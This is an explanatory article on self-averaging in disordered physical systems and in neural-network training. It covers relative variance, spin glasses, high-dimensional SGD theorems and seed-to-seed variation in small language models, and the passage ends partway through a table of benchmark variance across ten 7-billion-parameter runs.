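# Self-averaging quantities and run-specific behaviors in trained neural networks

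## What it means for a quantity to be self-averaging

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program starts with random weights, runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures the error of its outputs, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. The randomness comes mainly from the initial weights and the order of the examples. A random number generator chooses both, and a single number, the seed, determines its entire output. One complete training, from initial weights to final weights, is called a run.

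Suppose an engineer trains a network twice with the same data, architecture (the layout of its layers and connections) and settings, and changes only the random seed. The two networks end with nearly the same test loss, which is the average error on data not used in training, and nearly the same accuracy, which is the share of correct answers. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports the results of training an image classifier with 500 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The final accuracies were close together, and results around 90.5% were about as common as results around 91.0%. But the individual weights of two such networks are quite different, and so are their answers for some of the photographs. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites experiments in which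 changing one bit of the initial weights was enough to produce a vastly different network.

A scaling law is a smooth curve that gives test loss as a function of model size, data or computation. Developers fit one to small models to estimate the loss of a large model before they pay to train it. These forecasts would be of little use if two runs of the same size had very different test losses. Other properties have no comparable curve, such as the list of requests that a chatbot refuses, or the set of circuits in a network. A circuit is a small set of components that carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. A property is run-specific if it differs between runs with the same data, architecture and settings.

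Long before anyone trained large networks, physicists found that some quantities agree across samples of an impure material while others differ, as happens across training runs. They call the quantities that agree self-averaging.

### Frozen randomness and the relative variance

The physics concerns disordered systems, materials with random irregularities. A typical case is a metal such as gold with a few iron atoms scattered through it. Each iron atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, which in the simplest models points either up or down. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, depending on where the atoms happen to sit. The atoms stopped moving when the metal solidified, while the spins keep flipping with heat. Physicists call randomness of this frozen kind quenched disorder. In the standard model the energy is

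H = −Σ J_ij σ_i σ_j,

where σ_i is +1 or −1 for each spin and the couplings J_ij are random numbers that stay constant while the spins fluctuate. Every piece of metal has its own couplings. This is awkward for a theorist, as Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, point out: if the physical properties depended on the couplings, each piece would need a theory of its own.

The Soviet physicist Ilya Lifshitz introduced the concept that removes the difficulty for many properties. Take a large collection of samples, all of size N and all made in the same way, and measure some quantity X on each. The relative variance of X is its variance across the samples divided by the square of its mean:

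R = Var(X) / mean(X)²

The quantity X is self-averaging if R goes to 0 as N grows. Large samples then almost all have nearly the same value of X, so a theorist can average over every possible set of couplings and get the right answer for a particular large piece of metal.

Why should R go to 0? Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, credit the basic argument to Brout. Cut the sample into n blocks, each much larger than the distance over which spins influence one another. The blocks then vary almost independently. Let X be the sum of one contribution from each block, and let each contribution have mean μ and variance s². Means add, so the mean of X is nμ. Variances of independent quantities also add, so the variance of X is ns². Therefore

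R = ns² / (nμ)² = s² / (nμ²).

The number of blocks is proportional to the sample size N, so R falls as 1/N. The typical deviation relative to the mean is the square root of R, so it is ten times smaller in a sample a hundred times larger. Spins on either side of a boundary between blocks do interact, but Castellani and Cavagna note that this contribution grows only with the surface of the blocks and becomes negligible compared with the contribution from their volume.

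The argument fails if the blocks are correlated. If every pair of blocks has the same covariance c, a measure of how much they vary together, the variance of X becomes ns² + n(n−1)c, and R approaches c/μ² as n grows. Adding blocks averages out the variation specific to each block but not the variation they share. Physicists call a quantity strongly self-averaging if R falls as 1/N, and weakly self-averaging in the intermediate case where R falls as a smaller power of N.

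### Two quantities in a million coin tosses

A series of coin tosses is one of the simplest random systems, and it has both kinds of quantity. The fraction of heads in a million tosses of a fair coin has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of the square root of 0.25/1,000,000, or 0.0005. Almost every series of a million tosses will give a fraction between 0.498 and 0.502. Here R is exactly 1/N, or one millionth.

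The number of heads in the same tosses is odd with probability exactly one half, because the last toss decides it whatever the first 999,999 gave. If we write 1 for odd and 0 for even, the mean is 1/2, the variance is 1/4, and R equals 1 for any number of tosses. With a biased coin, whether the number is odd or even becomes harder to predict as the number of tosses grows. If each toss gives heads with probability p, the number of heads in N tosses is even with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)^N)/2. For a coin that lands heads one time in ten, this probability is 0.9 after a single toss, but after a hundred tosses it differs from one half by only about one part in ten billion.

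Changing one of a million coin tosses moves the fraction of heads by at most a millionth, but it always switches the number of heads between odd and even. This is why the fraction is self-averaging and the parity is not. Self-averaging is therefore a property of a quantity, not of a system, and we can't say whether a large system is predictable without naming the quantity to be predicted.

Because R compares the spread with the mean, it is undefined when the mean is zero, and its value depends on how the same facts are expressed. Suppose chatbots that differ only in their seed comply with a dangerous request 0.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 percentage points. R is 1 for the compliance rate, but about one in a million for the refusal rate, which averages 99.9% with the same standard deviation. Anyone studying a rare event therefore has to compute R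 for that event, because the complementary rate will look steady in any case. A small R at one size also doesn't prove self-averaging, which concerns how R changes as the size increases.

### Critical points

Brout's argument requires blocks much larger than the correlation length, the distance over which spins influence one another. No such blocks exist at a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetization. As the temperature approaches that value, the correlation length grows without limit, and all parts of a finite sample vary together.

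Wiseman and Domany simulated two-dimensional magnets in which each coupling was strong or weak at random. Far from the critical temperature, all the quantities they examined were strongly self-averaging. At the critical temperature, the relative variance of the magnetization did not go to 0 as the magnets grew, and neither did that of the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetization responds to an outside field. The energy of the same samples still self-averaged, but more slowly than far from the critical temperature.

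*Absence of Self-Averaging and Universal Fluctuations in Random Systems Near Critical Points* (Aharony and Harris, 1996) derives how R depends on the width L and correlation length ξ of a sample in d dimensions. When L is much larger than ξ, R falls as (L/ξ)^−d, which matches Brout's result because (L/ξ)^d is the number of independent blocks. When L is much smaller than ξ, R falls slowly unless the disorder alters the character of the transition. If the disorder does alter it, R approaches a constant that is the same for many different materials, and the distribution of results across samples keeps a fixed shape that is not a bell curve. Wiseman and Domany had expected R to fall slowly in this case too.

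Wiseman and Domany (1998) returned to this disagreement in *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems*. They simulated three-dimensional magnets with about a fifth of the sites left empty at random, on cubes from 4 to 64 sites wide, with between 1,479 and 32,000 samples at each width. The relative variance of the susceptibility levelled off at a constant, as Aharony and Harris had predicted. The simulations also showed why. Each finite sample has a slightly different critical temperature. These temperatures draw together as the samples grow, but the temperature range of the transition narrows at the same rate, so at any fixed temperature near the transition some samples remain above their critical temperature and others below. When Wiseman and Domany measured each sample at its own critical temperature, the distribution of susceptibilities became about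 70 times narrower. Most of the variation between samples had therefore come from comparing them at different stages of the transition, but the small part that remained also did not shrink with size.

R can even increase with system size. *Canonical equilibrium of mean-field O(n) models in the presence of random fields* (2025) reports simulations of magnets in which a separate random field acts on each spin. Near the critical temperature, the relative variances of magnetization and susceptibility increased steadily with the number of spins.

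### Spin glasses

A critical point is a single temperature, but in spin glasses, the standard models of magnets with conflicting couplings, self-averaging fails throughout a range of low temperatures. The failure affects only some quantities, while others in the same system still self-average.

The free energy, from which physicists derive most of a material's measurable properties, is self-averaging. *Spin Glass Identities and the Nishimori Line* (2008) proves that the variance of the total free energy is at most a constant times the number of spins, N. The mean total also grows in proportion to N, so R falls at least as fast as 1/N. The paper also proves that the probability that a sample's free energy per spin differs from the average by more than any fixed amount shrinks exponentially with N.

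The failure of self-averaging concerns how the spins are arranged. At low temperature, in the model where every spin interacts with every other, a sample can settle into any of many states, each a pattern of spins that persists because high energy barriers surround it. The overlap of two states measures their similarity. It is the product of a site's average spin in one state and its average spin in the other, averaged over all sites. A value near 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated. Y is the probability that two states drawn at random from one sample, each in proportion to how often the sample occupies it, have an overlap above a chosen threshold.

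Mézard, Parisi and colleagues (1984), in *Replica symmetry breaking and the nature of the spin glass phase*, calculated how Y varies from sample to sample in the limit of infinite size. If y is the mean of Y, their result for the mean of Y² comes to (y + 2y²)/3. Subtracting y² gives

Var(Y) = y(1 − y)/3, and so R = (1 − y)/(3y).

These expressions do not depend on the number of spins. With y = 0.7, the standard deviation of Y between infinitely large samples is about 0.26. The most probable value of Y is 1, well away from the mean of 0.7, so the mean describes the typical sample badly. Castellani and Cavagna likewise note that bimodal quantities, whose values fall into two separate clusters, do not self-average and may have a mean where there are hardly any samples.

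Physicists dispute how widely this result applies. In *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses*, Newman and Stein accept it for the model in which every spin interacts with every other. But they argue that the picture behind it cannot hold in any finite number of dimensions when spins interact only with their neighbors, which would exclude ordinary three-dimensional magnets. They add that nobody can directly measure the distribution of overlaps in a laboratory, while measurable quantities such as the free energy and the magnetization do self-average in these models. The 1984 result therefore shows what can happen in a large disordered system, but it may not apply to real alloys.

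Neural networks resemble the first model more closely than a piece of metal does, since a unit in one layer commonly connects to every unit in the next. In *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, Li (2025) treated each unit of a small trained network as a spin and each weight as a coupling, simulated the resulting magnet at a range of temperatures, and recorded the overlaps between its configurations. In a network learning to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the overlaps began to rise only after the loss and accuracy had stopped improving. Two snapshots of one network could therefore have similar loss and accuracy but clearly different overlaps. The test covers small networks and easy tasks, and it does not settle how overlaps vary between runs as networks grow.

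### What plays the part of disorder and of size in training

In training, a run takes the place of a sample of metal. The disorder comes from every choice that the engineer leaves to chance:

- the initial weights;
- the order in which the examples arrive and their grouping into batches;
- deliberate randomness in the training method, such as cropping images at random or switching off random units at each step;
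- hardware noise. Computers round the result of every addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of adding, and processors that work in parallel do not always keep to one order.

A training process that a one-bit change can alter will also amplify rounding errors, so reruns with an identical seed can still diverge. The comparison with a magnet is inexact in one respect, because a magnet's couplings stay fixed while its spins move, but training overwrites the initial weights and goes through its batches one after another. The disorder of a run therefore survives only through its effects on the final weights.

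The counterpart of size is less obvious, because a magnet has one size, the number of its spins, while training has several. A quantity may self-average as one of them grows but not as another does. Width, the number of units in a layer, is the closest to the number of spins. Theorists often let width go to infinity, a limit that *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist* (Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala, 2026) introduces among other methods from statistical physics. In some such limits, mathematicians have proved that certain averages follow the same course in every run. The amount of training data is another size.

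The number of test items is a third, and it is easy to overlook because it belongs to the measurement and not to the network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) shows how much it can matter. Its standard set-up reached an average accuracy of 94.42% on CIFAR-10, but some seeds exceeded 95%, which means over a tenth fewer errors. Even after long training, some pairs of seeds differed by more than a percentage point. The paper argues that the runs nevertheless hardly differ in quality. Suppose that each run gets test item i right with probability p_i, independently of the other items. With n items, the variance of the accuracy is the sum of all the p_i(1 − p_i), divided by n². For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and an average accuracy of 94.42%, this gives a standard deviation of at most 0.23 percentage points, enough for the best and worst of many runs to differ by a full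 point. The assumption of independent errors accurately predicted the observed variance once training had converged. Seeds chosen for their high test accuracy would then lose most of their lead on a fresh set of images.

A larger test set removes only the differences between runs that come from sampling error. If some runs have learned a skill and others have not, more test items make that difference clearer. The measured variance between runs is the true variance plus a sampling error term that falls as 1/n, where n is the number of test items, so the two can be separated only when n is large enough.

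The same separation applies to language models, which add a source of chance after training. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities, so one model with fixed weights can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Wiseman and Domany make a corresponding distinction in physics. Heat makes the magnetization of a single sample fluctuate over time. A long measurement of each sample averages out these fluctuations, leaving the differences between samples.

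Two imaginary cases show why the line matters for safety. In the first, every run of a training set-up yields a model that refuses a certain request half of the time. In the second, half of the runs yield models that always refuse it, and the other half yield models that never do. The average rate of refusal is 50% in both. Let p be a model's true rate and let a tester collect k answers from each model. Then

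Var(measured rate) = Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)/k,

where the first term is the variance between runs and the second is the effect of drawing answers at random. With 100 answers per model, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in the first case and 50 in the second. More answers shrink the former towards 0 and leave the latter where it is. Li's networks had both kinds of variation, in a milder form: repeated simulation of one network gave almost the same overlaps each time, and ten networks with the same training task gave a visibly wider spread. A tester with a single model can estimate only the second term, however many answers that model gives.

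## When the averages of a training process are provably the same in every run

Mathematicians have proved that, for some simple networks, the variance between training runs vanishes as the networks grow, so nobody needs to train many copies to estimate it. Physicists had long assumed this and had seen it in simulations. *Self-averaging and On-line Learning* (Reents and Urbanczik, 1998) proves the assumption under certain conditions and constructs two learning processes for which it is false.

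### From N weights to two overlaps

Their first example is the perceptron, the simplest neural network, which has N inputs and one weight for each. It multiplies every input by its weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. A second perceptron with fixed weights B, which theorists call the teacher, supplies the correct answers. The perceptron in training, the student, has weights w and receives one new random input ξ at a time. If it classifies ξ correctly, its weights stay as they are. After a wrong answer they change to

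w + (η/N) s ξ,

where s is the teacher's answer and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Although N weights change during a run, two numbers are enough to describe its progress:

- r = B·w, the sum of the products of matching weights, which measures the overlap of student and teacher;
- q = w·w, the squared length of the student's weight vector.

If B has length 1, r/√q is the cosine of the angle between w and B. If the entries of ξ are also drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the student and teacher disagree on a fraction arccos(r/√q)/π of inputs, so r and q determine the test error exactly. Physicists call such summary numbers order parameters.

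To find out how r and q move, hold w fixed and average over the next input. A wrong answer raises r by (η/N)|B·ξ|, and a right answer leaves it alone. The average change in r is

(η/N) (1 − r/√q)/√(2π).

The squared length q changes for two reasons. The correction pushes w away from its wrong answer, which shortens it. It also adds a new vector, whose own squared length is about η²/N because the squared length of ξ is close to N. The average change in q is therefore

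(η/N) · 2(r − √q)/√(2π) + (η²/N) · arccos(r/√q)/π.

Both changes are of order 1/N, so r and q move noticeably only after a number of examples proportional to N. Let t be the number of examples divided by N. As N goes to infinity, the small steps merge into two differential equations:

dr/dt = η (1 − r/√q)/√(2π)

dq/dt = 2η (r − √q)/√(2π) + η² arccos(r/√q)/π

When η = 1 and the student starts at right angles to the teacher (r = 0, q = 1), the overlap r initially grows at a rate of 0.40 and q initially shrinks at a rate of 0.30, while the error begins to fall from 50%. The equations contain no random term, so every large run from this start should follow the same curve.

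This derivation has a gap. The averages above are over one input only, so the r and q on the right-hand side still depend on all the earlier inputs. The usual argument replaces r and q with their averages over all runs, but this is valid only if they hardly vary between runs, which is what needs to be proved.

### Three conditions and a bound

Reents and Urbanczik proved that the order parameters are self-averaging for a large family of learning processes. Q is the list of order parameters, whose number must stay the same as N grows. The random change in Q at one step is F/N, and G(Q) is the average of F for very large N, so the differential equation is dQ/dt = G(Q). Their theorem has three conditions.

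- (a) **Smooth averaged dynamics.** Near the solution of the differential equation, |G(Q₁) − G(Q₀)| < C|Q₁ − Q₀| for some constant C. Neighboring points then move at nearly the same speed.
- (b) **Convergence of start and increments.** The starting value of Q differs from that of the differential equation by less than l(N). Near the solution, the average of F differs from G(Q) by less than h(N). Both l and h go to 0 as N grows.
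- (c) **Bounded growth.** The average of |F|² is less than C²(|Q| + 1)², even far from the solution.

The proof follows the mean squared distance between a run and the solution. At each step the randomness of the new example adds an amount of order 1/N². The distance that has already built up can also grow, but at most by a factor of about 1 + constant/N. Over tN steps the random contributions add up to something of order t/N, and the growth factors multiply to an exponential in t. The result is

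variance at time t ≤ 4(1/N + l² + h²) exp(4At),

where A is a constant that does not depend on N. For any fixed t, the right-hand side goes to 0 as N grows.

For a perceptron with a million inputs, A = 1 and l = h = 0, the bound on the variance between runs is about 0.0002 at t = 1, after a million examples. The standard deviation is therefore at most 0.015. At t = 5 the bound is about 1,900, which is too large to restrict quantities of order 1. The perceptron would need about nine trillion inputs to have the same guarantee at t = 5 as it has at t = 1 with a million. The real variance may be far smaller, because the proof allows deviations to grow exponentially throughout training, whereas they shrink near a stable solution. But the guarantee lasts only for a training time proportional to the logarithm of N.

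The theorem covers the order parameters and smooth functions of them, but not a student's answer to a particular input. Once r/√q reaches 0.9, every large run gets about 14% of inputs wrong. But the part of w perpendicular to B still points in a different random direction in each run, so two runs with independent starts and independent examples will disagree on about 20% of inputs.

### Two processes that break the conditions

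Condition (a) fails for a student that starts with all its weights at zero, because r/√q is undefined there. Simulations suggest that the perceptron self-averages from this start too, as long as all inputs come from the bell curve. Reents and Urbanczik then altered the inputs slightly. At each step they tossed a coin to choose between a bell-curve input and one fixed input, B/N, which is the teacher's weight vector scaled down to length 1/N.

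The first toss determines how the whole run goes. A student with zero weights gives no answer, which counts as an error, so the first input always causes a correction. If that input is B/N, the correction makes w an exact multiple of B, and the student then agrees with the teacher on everything and never changes. If the first input comes from the bell curve, w points in a random direction that has a small positive overlap with B. The student then always classifies B/N correctly, so it learns only from the other inputs, at the usual slow pace.

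At any later time, half of the runs have an error of 0 and the other half have some error e. The mean is e/2 and the variance is e²/4, so the relative variance R is 1 however large N is. The results are bimodal, as they are for some skills of real networks. Replacing B/N with a vector of zeros leaves the differential equations for r and q exactly the same, yet the process then does self-average, as far as simulations show. One therefore cannot tell from the averaged equations alone whether runs will agree.

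The second counterexample violates condition (c). It is a random walk whose steps depend on its current position:

J_new = J + (1/N)(Q − 1) ξ, with Q = J·J.

On average, one step raises Q by (Q − 1)²/N, which gives the differential equation dQ/dt = (Q − 1)². If Q starts at 0, the solution is t/(1 + t), which approaches 1 from below. If Q starts above 1, the solution reaches infinity in finite time. In a large system, almost every run that starts at 0 stays close to t/(1 + t).

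But very rarely, the first input is so large that Q jumps far above N. If Q reaches 10N, the next step takes it to about 100N on average, and the one after that to at least 10,000N. After twenty steps, the factor in front of N has more than a million digits. The probability of such a first step is tiny, but it does not shrink fast enough with N to offset this growth. The average of Q over all runs therefore goes to infinity as N grows, even though the fraction of runs that stay near the curve goes to 1.

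This weaker kind of agreement is called convergence in probability. Reents and Urbanczik proved that it requires condition (c) only near the solution. They compared the process with a copy that stops changing once it strays too far. The copy satisfies all three conditions, so it almost never strays that far, and until it does, it is identical to the original. An engineer who compared a thousand runs of the random walk would find that they agree, and would almost certainly not see the exception that dominates the average.

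Typical networks and averages over networks can also differ in less contrived cases. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) concerns deep networks before training, when all weights are random. Two different inputs become more alike from layer to layer if the weights are small, and less alike if they are large. For infinitely wide layers, the border between these regimes lies at a definite variance of the weights. The border lies above this value in a typical network of finite width, but below it in the average over many networks. This is why simulations and calculations had given different values for the border.

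### Randomness that survives in large systems

Later work covers many more tasks, and it also shows where runs keep differing however large the system is. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD*, studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training in small steps. They proved that, under regularity conditions, a fixed list u of summary numbers follows the equation

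du = h(u) dt + √Σ(u) dZ

as the dimension goes to infinity. Here h is the average drift, Σ is the strength of the noise, and Z is Brownian motion, the continuous form of a random walk. In all their examples Σ is 0 for the most natural summary numbers, so drift alone moves them. The drift depends on the step size. If the steps shrink exactly in proportion to 1/dimension, h contains a correction that disappears for smaller steps. The η² term in the perceptron's equation for q is a correction of this kind.

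Runs from the same start can still separate at a fixed point, a place where h(u) = 0. With no drift to follow, a run there depends on deviations that would be negligible anywhere else. One of their examples is the task of finding a hidden direction v in n dimensions from noisy matrices in which v appears with strength λ. A random first guess x has an overlap x·v of about 1/√n, which is almost exactly the fixed point at 0. If m is this overlap multiplied by √n, then

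dm = 4(λ − 1) m dt + 2√2 dZ.

When λ is below 1, the drift pulls m back towards 0, and SGD learns nothing on this timescale. When λ is above 1, the drift pushes m away from 0, and x·v ends up near either +√(λ − 1) or −√(λ − 1). The guesses x and −x fit the data equally well, so all runs end with the same loss, but the sign of x·v differs from run to run.

The escape time is also random. Under this equation, its mean grows like log n while its spread does not depend on n, so R falls only as 1/(log n)². The spread is still roughly 15% of the mean for a million dimensions and 8% for a trillion. At a given step during the period when runs escape, only some have begun to learn, much as only some of Wiseman and Domany's magnets had passed their critical temperature.

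A random start can also separate runs permanently. Ben Arous and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units, the units between input and output, to tell apart two clusters of points. Each hidden unit outputs zero or a positive number, and the network multiplies each output by a second-layer weight and adds the results. If both weights are positive, the total can never be negative, and the network assigns every point to the same class. The signs of these weights are random at the start. For compact clusters, half of all runs soon reach the best possible classifier, and the other half settle at one that misclassifies half of the data. Adding more inputs does not average out these two random signs. Reents and Urbanczik's condition (b) therefore fails, because the starting values of the order parameters do not converge to fixed numbers.

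A harder task has four clusters, two for each class, placed so that no straight boundary separates the classes. The random start ties each hidden unit to one of the four clusters, with equal probability, and the network succeeds directly only if every cluster has at least one unit. With four hidden units the probability is 4!/4⁴, or 3/32, so 29 runs in 32 get stuck. Simulated runs with 500 inputs agreed with this fraction. For K hidden units the formula in the paper is equivalent to

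P(success) = 1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K,

which gives 62% for 8 units, 96% for 16 and 99.96% for 32. Success is therefore run-specific in a narrow network, no matter how many inputs it has, but nearly certain in a wide one. Ben Arous and colleagues regard this as a rigorous example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks train well because they contain many small subnetworks, one of which is likely to have a lucky start.

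Apart from these exceptions, the deterministic equations can describe more than the total loss. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on a mixture of two groups, each with its own correct rule. They proved that the classifier's overlaps with the two rules and with the groups' centers follow differential equations up to any fixed time. These overlaps determine the error on each group. In one case the classifier did better at first on the group with the more varied data, and later on the group with more examples. Such a reversal is as predictable as the total error. A simulation with 1,000 inputs matched the equations closely.

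García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, bounded how far runs deviate from the predicted deterministic curve in networks where the effective weight of each input is a function of two trained numbers, such as their product. Up to any fixed time, the loss and the curvature of the loss surface deviate from that curve by at most a constant times d^(−ε), where d is the number of inputs and ε can be any number below 1/2. The relative variance therefore falls almost as fast as 1/d, the rate in Brout's argument for magnets.

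Most of these proofs assume Gaussian data, in which all numbers come from bell curves. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed this assumption for a broad class of tasks. The same differential equation holds for any noise with the same mean and variance, if the noise in different inputs is independent and has enough finite moments. This is because the network responds to weighted sums of many inputs, which by the central limit theorem are nearly Gaussian even if the inputs are not.

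The result holds only if the starting weights and cluster centers are spread over many inputs. If a few inputs dominate, the sums are no longer nearly Gaussian and the equation can change. The type of noise doesn't affect the predictable phases of training, but it does affect the random fluctuations near fixed points. The central limit theorem has an error of order 1/√d, which disappears from the main equation. Near a fixed point, the relevant deviations are also of order 1/√d, so the error matters. In an example by Gheissari and Jagannath, skew in the input distribution is enough to alter the random motion.

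### The effect of width

In the theorems above, the number of inputs goes to infinity. Other work keeps the data fixed and increases the width of the layers. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (2026) treats the units of a network with one hidden layer as interacting particles. Each unit responds to the combined output of all the others but contributes little to it, so the distribution of units evolves deterministically in the limit of infinite width. The remaining fluctuations also matter in real networks, and *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives their full probability distribution for the output of a two-layer network.

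Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Dynamics of finite width Kernel and prediction fluctuations*, calculated how much the predictions of deep networks vary between random initial weights during training. To a first approximation, the variance is proportional to 1/width. To test this, they trained 1,000 two-layer networks with 256 units each on a single example. The variance of the output on that example rose at first, then fell to zero because every network eventually fit it. On a test input, the variance did not return to zero. The variance was smaller when training changed the networks' internal features more.

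The 1/width rule applies to a fixed amount of data. In two-layer linear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the variance between runs is proportional to the number of training examples divided by the width, or to the input dimension divided by the width if every example is new. Widening such a network while enlarging its data set proportionally therefore does not reduce this variance. The approximation also breaks down once the number of examples is comparable to the width.

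They also trained six-layer networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, eight at each width. All eight received the same batches in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. The wider networks varied less when compared at equal training accuracy, but more at equal training time, because they learned faster and had reached a later stage. The calculation meets the usual standard of rigor in physics but is not a formal proof. It also holds only for a limited training time. In later experiments with larger data sets and long training, the loss approached its lowest limiting value more slowly than 1/width.

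### What large language models do not satisfy

Nearly all the proofs of these theorems require a fresh example at every step. This assumption fits language models fairly well. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) note in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* that developers of large language models use most of their text only once or twice.

The assumptions about size fit large language models much less well. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) gives differential equations for two-layer networks and for a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words. Only the input dimension goes to infinity, while the numbers of hidden units and attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) and the length of the text stay fixed. In a large language model, all of these are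 large.

Zhou and colleagues studied networks whose width and input dimension grow together. The student and the teacher are two-layer networks with k hidden units each, so the number of overlaps between their units, k², grows with width, and the requirement of a fixed number of order parameters fails. Early in training, two order parameters are still enough, because the student learns only a coarse approximation of the teacher and none of its units resembles a particular teacher unit. Later, the student's units specialize, each aligning with one teacher unit. After that, Zhou and colleagues found no small set of order parameters whose evolution depends only on the set itself.

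Specialization takes a number of examples of order k^r/(log k)^(r−2), where r is at least 3 and depends on the type of unit. This is far more than any fixed multiple of k, so the older theorems do not cover training that long. Zhou and colleagues assume without proof that the order parameters agree between runs in this setting. Even if they do, chance determines which student unit specializes to which teacher unit, because all student units start out alike.

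Work on attention divides in a similar way. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified task in which a few order parameters describe the training of several heads, and the usual kind of differential equation suffices. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) allows more realistic attention matrices, whose complexity grows with the dimension. A finite list of numbers still determines the loss at any moment, but predicting how those numbers change requires further numbers, which depend on still more, without end. The paper proves that this infinite list follows a deterministic course up to any fixed time, and that a finite part of it gives a very accurate approximation. The proof assumes Gaussian data and texts of fixed length.

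The words in a sentence depend on one another, so real text is not a set of independent inputs, and it is not Gaussian either. Gheissari and Jagannath state that independence is essential to their argument. Most of these theorems also concern plain SGD with one example at a time, whereas developers train language models with methods that process many examples at once and adapt the step size for each weight.

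Training time is a further obstacle. A language model with layers 10,000 units wide that trains on ten trillion tokens (word fragments) receives a billion tokens per unit of width. If t corresponds to that ratio, a bound that grows like exp(4t) is useless, and the theorems that hold up to a fixed time do not specify how large the network must be. No existing theorem therefore implies that two training runs of a large language model will reach the same test loss, and only repeated runs can show how closely their losses agree.

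## How closely loss and scaling curves agree across repeated runs

Training a language model a second time takes as much compute as the first time, so researchers have rarely done it, and mostly with small models. Apart from a few failed runs, the published runs agree closely on loss and on broad averages of accuracy, but much less on individual answers.

### Fifty runs of small language models

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens of English text. Each run's seed determined its initial weights and the make-up of its batches. Runs of the same size generally reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and accuracy rose with model size in much the same way across seeds.

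Van der Wal and colleagues found two exceptions, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. On four tests where every model did better than guessing, only these runs were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Spikes therefore occurred in two of the ten runs at the largest size and none of the forty smaller ones, but two cases are too few to tell whether spikes become more common as models grow.

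The normal runs also differed in quality. Van der Wal and colleagues standardized the scores on each test, so that the variance between runs was 1, and then averaged each run's scores over the four tests. The variance of this average would be 1/4 if the tests varied independently, and 1 if each run had the same standardized score on all four. It was 0.98 at 410 million parameters, where the failed runs did badly on all four tests. At the other sizes it was between 0.58 and 0.84, so some runs were better than others on several tests. Standardized scores do not show how many percentage points separated them.

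The failed runs began to differ from the others long before their accuracy fell. At each saved point in training, the researchers computed 14 statistics of the model's parameters, such as their average size and spread. They then used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a sequence into a few recurring states, to assign each point to one of five states. The normal runs passed through the states in order. The failed runs entered one of the states too early, never made the usual transition to the next, and later returned to an earlier one. A version fitted to the 31-million-parameter models could also identify the failed runs among the 410-million-parameter models. However, forecasts of final accuracy became reliable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so the method does not yet provide an early warning.

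Runs with similar accuracy still gave many different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the fraction of questions on which two runs choose the same option, and p_e is the fraction expected if they chose independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between seed 0 and the other runs settled at about 0.5. For questions with four equally popular options, p_e is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs choose the same option on 62.5% of questions.

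Agreement (kappa) peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had learned very little. The researchers suspect that all the models were then giving the same wrong default answers. Kappa stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end, so more than 130,000 further steps did not increase agreement.

Averages of narrow behaviors can also vary. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports how repeated runs of BERT, an earlier language model, scored on a test of whether a model links pronouns to occupations in line with gender stereotypes. The score averaged 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between runs. The test requires additional training, which is also random, but that alone would have produced a spread of only about 0.05, so most of the variation came from the original BERT runs. Measures of gender bias also varied widely in PolyPythias, though van der Wal and colleagues attribute that to unreliable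 tests.

### Where the evidence stops

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, on 210 billion tokens each time. This appears to be the largest published set of repeated runs. All ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The table gives the final results on six tests, with the relative variance R calculated from them.

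| Test | Questions | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.12 | 0.000003 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.93 | 0.39 | 0.00003 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.71 | 0.87 | 0.0005 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.80 | 2.04 | 0.0007 |
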